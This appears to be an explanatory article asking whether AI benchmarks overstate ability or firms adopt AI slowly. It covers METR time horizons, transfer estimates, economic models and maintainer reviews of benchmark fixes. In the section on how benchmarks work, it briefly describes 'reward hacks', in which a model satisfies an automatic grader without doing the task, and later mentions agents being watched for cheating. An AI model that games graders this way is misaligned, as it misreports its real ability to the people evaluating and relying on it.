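# Why AI Scores Well on Benchmarks but Adds Less at Work: Overstated Ability or Slow Adoption

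## The gap and the two explanations for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Their effect on the economy is much harder to find, and economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about why. Some think the tests make the models look more capable than they are on real work. Others think the ability is real but firms need years to put it to use. The answer affects forecasts of when AI could replace much of human labour, because many of them extend the trend in test scores.

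The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best public models, that was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had switched to new, harder tasks between the two estimates, so they are only roughly comparable, but the increase is clear.

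Output statistics show a less dramatic change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 3.6%, for the third quarter alone, scaled up to a yearly rate. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution.

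A third figure falls between the other two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models the jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

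### How benchmarks and time horizons work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The simplest benchmarks are exams with an answer key. In more demanding ones, the model has to finish a job in a computer environment. If the job is to repair a program, a short script can run the repaired program through a series of tests and record a pass or a fail. Because nobody has to read the code, each attempt costs little, and the result is the same no matter who runs the test. But the score leaves out anything a script cannot check, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code next year.

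Automatic grading still takes a good deal of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps, and adjust it on a small practice set. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools and budget. They then run the model six times on every task in a larger set. Software and people search the results for "reward hacks", in which the model satisfies the grader without doing the task, and reviewers correct those scores before anyone computes a result.

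The result is a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, on the grounds that the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks. For each model it then fits a logistic curve, which in one form reads

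p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. If β is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, but people misread it as the time a model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. People also misread the 50% success rate, which is an average across tasks of that length, as the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of METR's tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

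The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Horizons vary even more by field, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The people whose times METR records start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a model with an eight-hour horizon has not matched a day's work by someone familiar with it.

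Automatic grading creates one weakness. If a script can grade a task, AI companies can also use it to train a model on that task through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a pass. Companies do this on a very large scale. The METR author argues that a gradable task would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating the models' ability at all, and such tasks are hard to build. Scores may therefore rise fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

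Transfer is the share of benchmark successes that would also count as successes in real work. METR's November 2026 update, which reported the 27-hour horizon, also tried to assess transfer with tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is a specialised job, and METR's employees are demanding judges of it, so the result is little evidence about other work, such as bookkeeping.

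### Adoption, hours of use and value

At work, "people are using AI" can mean at least three things. Adoption is the number of people or firms that use a technology at all. Intensity is how much of their working time they spend using it. Usefulness is the value a model adds to real work, minus the time and money spent using and checking it.

The share of people who use AI, the share of work hours it assists and the resulting productivity gain can differ enormously. One study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was smaller still, between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives all three sets of numbers.) Dividing the gain by the hours gives 25% at both ends of the range, so the estimate amounts to assuming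 that an hour with AI is worth about a quarter more than an hour without it. The data are more than two years old and are weak evidence of usage in late 2026, but they show how a technology can be widely used and still add little to output.

Comparisons with earlier technologies have the same problem. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question.

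Benchmarks leave out the time people spend checking a model's work. If a model's draft saves an analyst two hours but takes ninety minutes to verify, the analyst gains half an hour. The gain can vanish if errors are serious and hard to spot, and the METR author thinks that some tasks are worth automating only when a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Checking time also does not fall in proportion as models improve. A model that needs half as many corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each correction will take longer.

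### Two explanations, and two meanings of "measurement error"

Benchmark overstatement is the explanation that scores exceed what models can do on real work, so their small economic effect roughly matches their actual ability. Diffusion lag is the explanation that models can do the work, but the gains will come later because people and firms take time to adopt them and reorganise around them.

Both camps sometimes talk about "measurement error", but the phrase can mean either that benchmarks overstate ability or that economic statistics miss gains that have already happened. Gross domestic product mostly counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot answer that replaces a paid consultation can lower measured output while leaving the user better off. Firms may also spend heavily on retraining and reorganising that the statistics do not count as investment. This is the idea behind the "productivity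 J-curve", in which measured productivity dips and then rises.

AI is doing less than people think if the benchmarks are wrong, and more if the statistics are wrong. In the dispute over benchmarks and usefulness, "measurement error" means error in the benchmarks.

### Who holds which view

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejects slow adoption as the explanation, under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is internet slang for a comforting excuse). He borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy at once, so an AI with the same abilities should too. Patel argues that an AI should find it even easier, because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and an employer could start another copy of a model it had already vetted,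 whereas hiring a stranger is risky. Companies hire strangers despite that risk, so if they are not buying AI labour on a similar scale, Patel concludes that the models cannot do the job. He attributes much of this to their inability to learn at work as people do.

Patel argues that models are becoming impressive much faster than they are becoming useful. He makes an exception for coding, where he says models already provide a lot of value, and he still expects AI to match human workers within a decade or two.

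The immigrant comparison works well against the claim that current models are the equal of human employees, but less well against the more modest claim that they can do many of the tasks within a job. An immigrant engineer fills an existing vacancy, but if a model can do only six of the engineer's ten tasks, the firm has to redesign the job before it saves anything. That delay is compatible with real ability, though anyone who explains it this way also concedes to Patel that the model can't do the other four tasks.

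Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reaches a similar conclusion from company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply with those he derives from figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that discrepancy could come from Naam's method, because he gets the benchmark-based estimates by converting scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR-style horizons. He argues that tasks a machine can mark are bound to be tidier than real work, and does not accuse anyone of rigging the tests.

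Hong and colleagues at Epoch also attribute the gap to limited ability. They think a task yields most of its value once a model's work is good enough to accept without repair. Below that threshold, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Benchmark scores could therefore climb for years while output barely moved, and the gains would arrive task by task as models reached the threshold. Epoch has seen this happen once, with basic chart-making, and has since partly automated that step. But a research group that studies AI is probably among the readiest to adopt it, and a hospital or a bank might take far longer to do the same.

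Many economists, prominently Erik Brynjolfsson and Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University, expect a delay based on the history of technology. They usually reason that a new technology produces gains only after complementary investment, meaning spending on data, software, training and reorganisation. This explanation can hold even if benchmarks are inaccurate, as long as models can already do enough to make the investment worthwhile.

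The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold both views. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also argue that benchmarks are misleading. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. But the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are best at, and measures little of lawyers' daily work. Kapoor welcomed METR's new judgment tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them, Newsroom America reports.

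Narayanan and Kapoor argue just as firmly that diffusion is slow. They distinguish adoption, when people and firms choose to use a product, from the later changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms that let them get the most out of it. Developers need lessons from each stage to improve the technology, so slow use also holds back ability. If that is right, slow adoption and limited ability reinforce each other. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when validated internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They use the case to explain why adoption lags in fields where safety matters, but it also shows a test overstating what a system can do. A hospital that holds off buying AI because of such failures will look like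 a slow adopter in the statistics, even if its doubts about the test scores are correct.

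## Whether the two explanations can be separated, and what each predicts

As with the hospital that holds off buying AI, slow adoption and limited ability could each explain the gap between benchmark scores and output. A formula makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that AI's gain in some field of work is the product of five terms:

realised gain = benchmark score × transfer × adoption × share of work covered × return once work is reorganised

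Each term runs from 0 to 1. The score is the share of benchmark tasks passed, transfer is the share of those passes that hold up in real work, and adoption is the share of firms using the model. The share of work covered is the portion of their work that these firms give the model. The return is the fraction of the possible benefit that they get, which rises as they redesign jobs around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor, restating the thesis of AI as Normal Technology, describe a long causal chain between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. The formula assigns a number to each link in such a chain. Benchmark overstatement means that transfer is low, while diffusion lag means that adoption, the share of work covered and the return are low but will rise.

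A model that scores 0.8 can produce the same gain in different ways. If transfer is 0.25 and the last three terms multiply to 0.4, the gain is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08. If transfer is 0.5 and the last three terms multiply to 0.2, the gain is also 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. In the first case, the model fails at most real work and firms have made fairly good use of it. In the second, the model is twice as good at real work, but firms have made half as much use of it. An economist who knows only the score and the gain can work out that the terms in between multiply to 0.1, but can't tell the two cases apart.

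The two cases predict different future gains. Suppose developers never released another model, and every firm eventually adopted this one and reorganised fully, so that the last three terms all reached 1. The gain would rise to 0.2 in the first case, 2.5 times today's, and to 0.4 in the second, five times today's. A forecaster therefore needs to know which case holds, even though current output looks the same in both.

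Revenue doesn't separate the two explanations either. Patel takes firms' low spending on AI labour as a sign of limited ability, but revenue depends on all five terms and also on price, which competition can push far below what the work is worth to the buyer. Adoption and productivity figures "cut both ways", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Fast uptake suggests that the barriers to diffusion are lower than history implies. The lack of a visible effect on the whole economy fits slow integration or the early part of a J-curve, but limited ability would produce the same pattern.

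Statisticians call this an identifiability problem: several sets of hidden values fit the data equally well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, met a version of it when they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They modelled each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every α while halving every C and D. The team solved this by convention, setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That works for comparing models with one another. It would not work for transfer, because a forecaster needs its actual value, and only a measurement can supply that. Epoch AI uses the same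 method for its capabilities index, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* treats the index's link to real-world impact as something researchers still have to establish.

More benchmarks would not necessarily help. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error in the benchmark, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, so noise grows as validity falls. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the noise but not the systematic error they share, such as the advantage a model gets from training on tasks that software can grade. If that advantage is about the same for every leading model, benchmarks will rank the models correctly while overstating the ability of each. A correct ranking is therefore poor evidence that benchmark performance carries over to work.

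### Why the terms move together

Transfer and adoption are also less independent than the formula implies. A firm that has to rewrite every draft a model produces will stop paying for it, so poor transfer lowers adoption. If adoption rose in proportion to transfer, doubling transfer would also double adoption and so quadruple the gain. Some of what looks like slow adoption would then be a reaction to poor work, and better models would remove that part without any change in how firms operate.

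Better models can also need less integration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. A model that can work reliably through an ordinary screen doesn't need a special connection to each of a firm's programs. The lack of such a connection could therefore be called either an integration problem or a missing skill in the model. Amodei also described old software that a firm must rewrite before an AI tool can run. He said the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to, and that takes time.

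*The Deployment Wall* (2026) makes the case for diffusion lag by comparing firms. It draws on research into absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. It argues that because leading models are now broadly available, differences in results must come from differences between firms. But the same model's abilities can transfer well to one firm and poorly to another because their work differs. An insurer that writes thousands of similar letters may get more from a model than a shipyard, however well the shipyard is organised. And even if organisation explained every difference between firms, it would not explain why the average gain is small.

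The hardest cases to classify involve scaffolds that take a lot of work to build. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that the scaffold gave the agents specialised roles, including one to catch cheating. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the people who wrote the instructions. If an ordinary firm fails to repeat the result, a sceptic can conclude that the model lacks the ability to work from a normal brief, while someone who believes in diffusion lag can conclude that the firm doesn't yet have the complements it needs, a good prompt and scaffold.

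Missing context is also hard to assign to just one of the two explanations. Patel suggested to Amodei that coding agents progressed quickly because a codebase acts as an external memory, which most jobs lack. If so, a firm could supply the missing context by writing down what its staff know, or a developer could build a model that learns it on the job.

### Whether the distinction is only verbal

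In examples like these, the dispute may be only about words. Two people might agree on what a scaffold costs and how well the model performs with it, but disagree about whether to count the lack of a scaffold as a missing ability. No further experiment would settle that, and if every case were like this, measurement could not separate the two explanations.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving skills from one model to another, counts a capability as present when average performance on similar questions stays significantly above a baseline, even after small changes in wording. It separates "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which need further training. A user can bring out a latent capability today by learning to write better prompts, but has to wait for the developer to add an absent one. The two cases therefore call for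 different spending by different people and affect forecasts differently, whatever they are called.

The definition is less helpful when bringing out a skill is very expensive, since even a prompt of several thousand lines counts as a prompt. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised this problem with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), where they discuss an imagined agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but only by checking every step three times, which would make it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, said that such an agent would be "super convincing" because he did not think cost would remain a significant barrier for long. He had seen nothing at the time to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents that reliable. Two people with very different expectations therefore agreed on how to classify a hard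 case before anyone had observed it, which is unusual in a dispute about words.

An experiment can also separate missing ability from missing inputs. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and breaks each job into tasks that depend on earlier ones. For a task X, it defines capability as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

This is the chance that the model succeeds at X when the experimenter sets the answers to the earlier tasks. The experimenter can let the model find its own answers or give it correct or wrong ones. If the model does much better with correct answers than with its own, its weakness is in the earlier tasks. If it fails even with correct answers, it can't do X.

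The same design would suit office work. Suppose a model writes an acceptable contract summary 30% of the time from an ordinary brief. Researchers could then give it every document and unwritten rule that the firm's lawyer relies on. A rise to 90% would mean the model had lacked information the firm could have provided, while a rise to only 35% would mean the model could not do the work. The third arm, with out-of-date documents, would show how much messy records hurt the model's performance. However, researchers can supply only the inputs they have thought to list, and experienced workers often can't explain everything they know.

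If a firm could make the model work, but only at great expense, the disagreement is about whether to call the problem overstated ability or slow adoption. The explanations differ about facts when the question is whether the model would work at little expense or fail however much the firm spent. A lower price can end the dispute over wording. For example, when a scaffold that cost a million dollars becomes a free feature of a product, the firm no longer has to pay for it to make the model work.

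### Jagged ability and the benchmark average

A benchmark can mislead even without cheating or grading errors. AI models are often "jagged", meaning they do well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out what follows if benchmarks sample different tasks from the ones users bring.

He begins by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more the further apart the pylons are. Half the spans are two metres long and half are eight metres, so an engineer calculates an average span of five metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the walker can safely cross spans of up to six metres on average, the engineer would conclude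 that the bridge is safe, but the walker's average is over the limit, so the walker is right to stay off it.

The full model replaces the bridge with a line of possible tasks. The AI knows the answers at scattered points along it, and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders randomly along the line, so the AI becomes less certain as it gets further from a known point. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

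σ² = d(X − d)/X

This averages X/6 over the gap. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap has length 1/λ, so the average error on a benchmark that takes one item from each gap, or one from each domain of knowledge, is 1/(6λ). Users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, so more of them fall in long gaps. The gap around a typical user's task has an average length of 2/λ, which makes the user's average error 1/(3λ). This is twice the benchmark error, so the benchmark makes the model look twice as reliable as it is in use.

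The factor depends on how uneven the gaps are. It equals 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The factor is 1 for evenly spaced knowledge, 1.36 for the bridge, and 2 for random spacing. It could be higher in a field with a few enormous gaps. Gans has no data on real gaps, and his result applies only to benchmarks that under-sample the sparse regions. A test that drew its items at random from real jobs would not have this flaw. The model shows that a correctly graded benchmark can overstate reliability, but it doesn't give the size of the overstatement for any particular benchmark.

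Its account of adoption is more useful for separating the explanations, because it produces both of them. Gans sets the value of using the AI on a task at 1 − σ²/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who trusted the benchmark would expect users to adopt the AI at half that tolerance, 1/(6λ). Users whose tolerance lies between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ) are right to refuse the AI, even though it would seem worth adopting based on the benchmark.

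Tolerance for errors also explains why the same model can succeed in one product and fail in another. Narayanan told Cotra that research tools were more useful than shopping agents because they only produce text, while shopping agents take actions that can be expensive to undo.

Now suppose users could see in advance which tasks the AI would do well. At the exact tolerance where a user without this knowledge gains nothing, Gans's formulas imply that an informed user of the same model would hand over about 60% of tasks and get about a third of the value of a perfect AI. People learn which tasks suit the AI by trial and error, which Gans shows can be slow when tasks vary in many ways. A rise in value as they learn would be diffusion lag. A jagged model's benchmark scores can therefore overstate its reliability while much of its value remains unused.

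Doubling the scale, λ, halves error both on the benchmark and in use, so the ratio between them stays the same. Users reach the reliability measured on the benchmark one doubling later, so this kind of overstatement delays the benefits of AI without preventing them. It also makes adoption abrupt, because in the model a blind user gains nothing from better AI until the AI crosses the threshold, and then uses it for everything.

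### Weak links

A third explanation needs neither inflated scores nor slow adoption. Most products require many different tasks, and output can stay low if people still have to do some of them. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". With a limited number of tasks, their production function has the form

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

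where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. In this formula σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so every task is essential and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest one.

When σ = ½, for example, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). If a firm does ten tasks at a level of 10 each, its output is 1. If AI then does six of them in unlimited quantities, output rises only to 2.5, or to 6.25 if the workers it frees spread themselves evenly over the other four. With nine tasks automated and no workers moved, output would be 10. Each further task automated adds more than the last, because fewer human tasks remain to limit output. The five-term formula leaves out this increase because it multiplies the share of work covered by a constant return. A forecaster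 who saw a modest gain at 60% coverage and extended it in a straight line to 90% would greatly underestimate the gain.

In the weak-links model, unlike under diffusion lag, adoption is immediate, but the gains in output still take a long time to appear. Firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as the costs are equal. The switch brings no gain at first, since the firm pays the same either way. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US industries the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. At that rate, a machine that had just matched a worker would be about a third more productive than the worker after ten years.

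They reach this estimate through growth accounting for the private business sector and several industries. If firms had kept automating only the tasks they had automated by 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023 would not have happened. The calculation depends on which tasks firms automated in each period, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic", and it is the weakest part of the evidence.

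In one of their two simulations of the future, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, so that date is better read as the point where the model stops working. Even in this simulation, growth does not explode until the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research: computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

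Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in this model is specific to AI. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks together, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It includes no separate way for AI research to speed up further AI research. It also assumes that a machine either takes over a task or leaves the worker no better at it, although many people use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. If AI makes people faster at the remaining tasks, the weak links get stronger and growth comes sooner. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model. Existing methods can best test the objection about people working with AI, because a controlled trial can compare people doing the same task with and without it.

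Models may be unable to do the remaining four tasks, so weak links can partly reflect limited ability. But the benchmark scores for the other six could still be accurate, and the mistake would be using them to predict performance on the whole job.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Benchmark scores and workplace output alone can't separate the two explanations, so researchers need situations in which AI's ability changes while the organisation of work stays the same, or the reverse. The two explanations predict different results in six such situations.

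| Observation | If benchmarks overstate ability | If diffusion lags | If weak links limit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a model that stays the same | Levels off early | Grows for years as firms reorganise | Levels off once people do only the remaining tasks |
| Use when a better model comes out | Jumps without reorganisation | Changes little at first | Jumps, but output barely moves |
| Gains where friction is lowest | Small there too | Large there | Small wherever people still do essential steps |
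| Clients' verdicts on real work | Reject much of what resembles benchmark successes | Accept most of it | Accept the separate tasks |
| Adoption across occupations | Follows ability on real work | Differs with rules and institutions where ability is equal | Follows ability, with little effect on output per worker |
| New firms built around AI, against incumbents | Similar productivity | New firms far ahead | Both limited by the same human tasks |

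To test an unchanged model, a developer could keep one version on sale while researchers followed the same firms for several years, recording the hours saved and the hours spent checking. Continued growth in value would favour diffusion lag. But firms would have to use the same scaffold at the same price throughout, or better software around the model could produce the growth. Many firms would also switch to newer models, and those that stayed would probably be the ones that liked the old one most. Even without these problems, growth might not reflect diffusion lag, because users who learn which tasks a jagged model does well will get more from it without reorganising anything. Records of which tasks they gave it, and whether their procedures changed, would help to distinguish this learning from reorganisation.

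The release of a new model offers the opposite test, because ability changes overnight while most firms stay the same. If customers' use jumps within days, their organisation was not what had been limiting it. Researchers could compare firms that changed only the model with firms that stayed on the old one. The increase would have to last, since price cuts, publicity and curiosity also raise use. However, a firm that has spent two years connecting its systems to an AI supplier can switch to the new model in minutes. Its sudden jump would depend on that earlier investment, and so would partly support the diffusion-lag explanation.

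Some buyers face far more obstacles than others to adopting the same product. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and young startups adopt tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company, which has to get through legal and security reviews and explain the purchase to several layers of managers. The product is identical, so its ability can't explain the difference in timing, though it could still explain the size of the gain once both have it. Amodei sells the product and has reason to blame the buyers for delays, but he also said that current models fall short of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He thought everyone in the room would know if they were that good.

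AI companies probably face the least friction, so their own productivity is important evidence. Cotra and Narayanan considered what outsiders could learn from full access to these companies' logs, surveys and internal trials. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI systems were rapidly taking on the authority of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. But AI companies mostly do software work, where models are strongest, so large gains there could come from either low friction or unusually high transfer. A fairer test would include tasks outside software at the same companies, such as sales and accounting.

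Clients' verdicts on paid work come closest to measuring transfer directly. In a good design, clients would commission real jobs and decide whether to accept the results without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. Rejection of the model's work would favour benchmark overstatement only if the model had the same information as the person and a scaffold as good as the one behind its benchmark score. The three-arm design from *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* could check the information condition by supplying the missing information to some models and not others. Cotra also asks whether training on games and simulated tasks carries over to messy ones, such as booking flights. Strong carry-over would count against Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Outsiders struggle to test this because they don't know what the companies trained their models on.

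Researchers can compare occupations by plotting how well AI does a job's tasks against how much people in that job use it. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) does this for nine occupations. It tests AI agents on work scenarios from each one, and counts a scenario as in real use if its component tasks appear at least four times in an index of people's conversations with AI. The measure of ability is itself a benchmark, so low use despite high measured ability is not clear evidence of diffusion lag. If the benchmark overstates what agents can do, the plot will show unused ability even in occupations that have none. Using clients' acceptance rates instead would remove this circularity. Conversation counts are also weak evidence of whether the AI's answers were good, as the index's own paper acknowledges.

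New firms have no old habits to change and can arrange their work around AI from the start. *The Deployment Wall* cites older research which holds that a superior technology in an unprepared organisation will underperform an inferior one in a ready organisation. If so, AI-based startups should beat incumbents that use the same models. To test this, researchers would have to count every startup founded in a given year, including the failures, because the survivors alone would look impressive under any explanation. They would also have to compare firms that sell the same thing, because founders choose markets where AI already works well. An accounting startup that takes only simple clients, for example, may look more productive than a firm that takes everyone.

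A randomised trial could test both explanations by giving some firms a better model, some help with reorganisation, some both, and the rest neither. If the better model alone raised output, ability had been the limit, and if reorganisation alone did, firms had not been making full use of the old model. The group given both matters because, under Gans's threshold, a firm just below the point of adoption might gain nothing from a slightly better model, but a lot if its staff also learned which tasks to hand over. A trial that tested each change only separately could find no effect from either when both were needed.

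## Benchmark results judged again by stricter standards

One way to measure transfer is to have experts judge work that has already passed an automatic grader. In March 2026, METR published a study that did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which counts as correct if the repaired program passes a set of tests.

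In a real project, a programmer submits a fix as a "pull request", and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it into the official code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The five models that wrote them date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

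Maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic grader, compared with 35 points before it. These differences imply that the average model scored about 58% with the grader and an adjusted 33% with the maintainers, which puts transfer at a little under 0.6. The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its rough 95% interval is 55% to 81%, so transfer could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7.

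The design had biases in both directions. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human fixes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, though they would normally expect a programmer to write them.

Maintainers who rejected a fix said whether it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written by the project's standards. Some of the code rejected as badly written had more than trivial faults. When METR also counted a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted difference shrank only from 35 points to 24.

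Higher benchmark scores sometimes came from fixes that maintainers still rejected. Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fix had failed the tests, while Claude Opus 4's failed only on code quality. This fits the view of Hong and colleagues at Epoch that ability can rise for some time before the work is good enough to use without repair.

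The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable fixes. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better prompts might also have solved many of the quality problems. But someone has to write the comments and read the second version, and the study did not measure how long that takes. Controlled trials of developers, including METR's own, come closer to measuring that time.

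### Stricter tests, and tests that are too strict

A benchmark can also apply maintainers' standards from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each task. A fix scores zero if it misses any requirement they marked as a "blocker". Software checks whatever it can, such as whether the model changed unrelated files. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken program, where they should fail. A language model judges readability and style.

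In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50, with 6.3%. These percentages depend heavily on which tasks Cognition chose, so they don't estimate how many everyday fixes a maintainer would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a newer version with two overlapping sets of tasks, and the larger set again consists of hard tasks. Developers have released stronger models since June.

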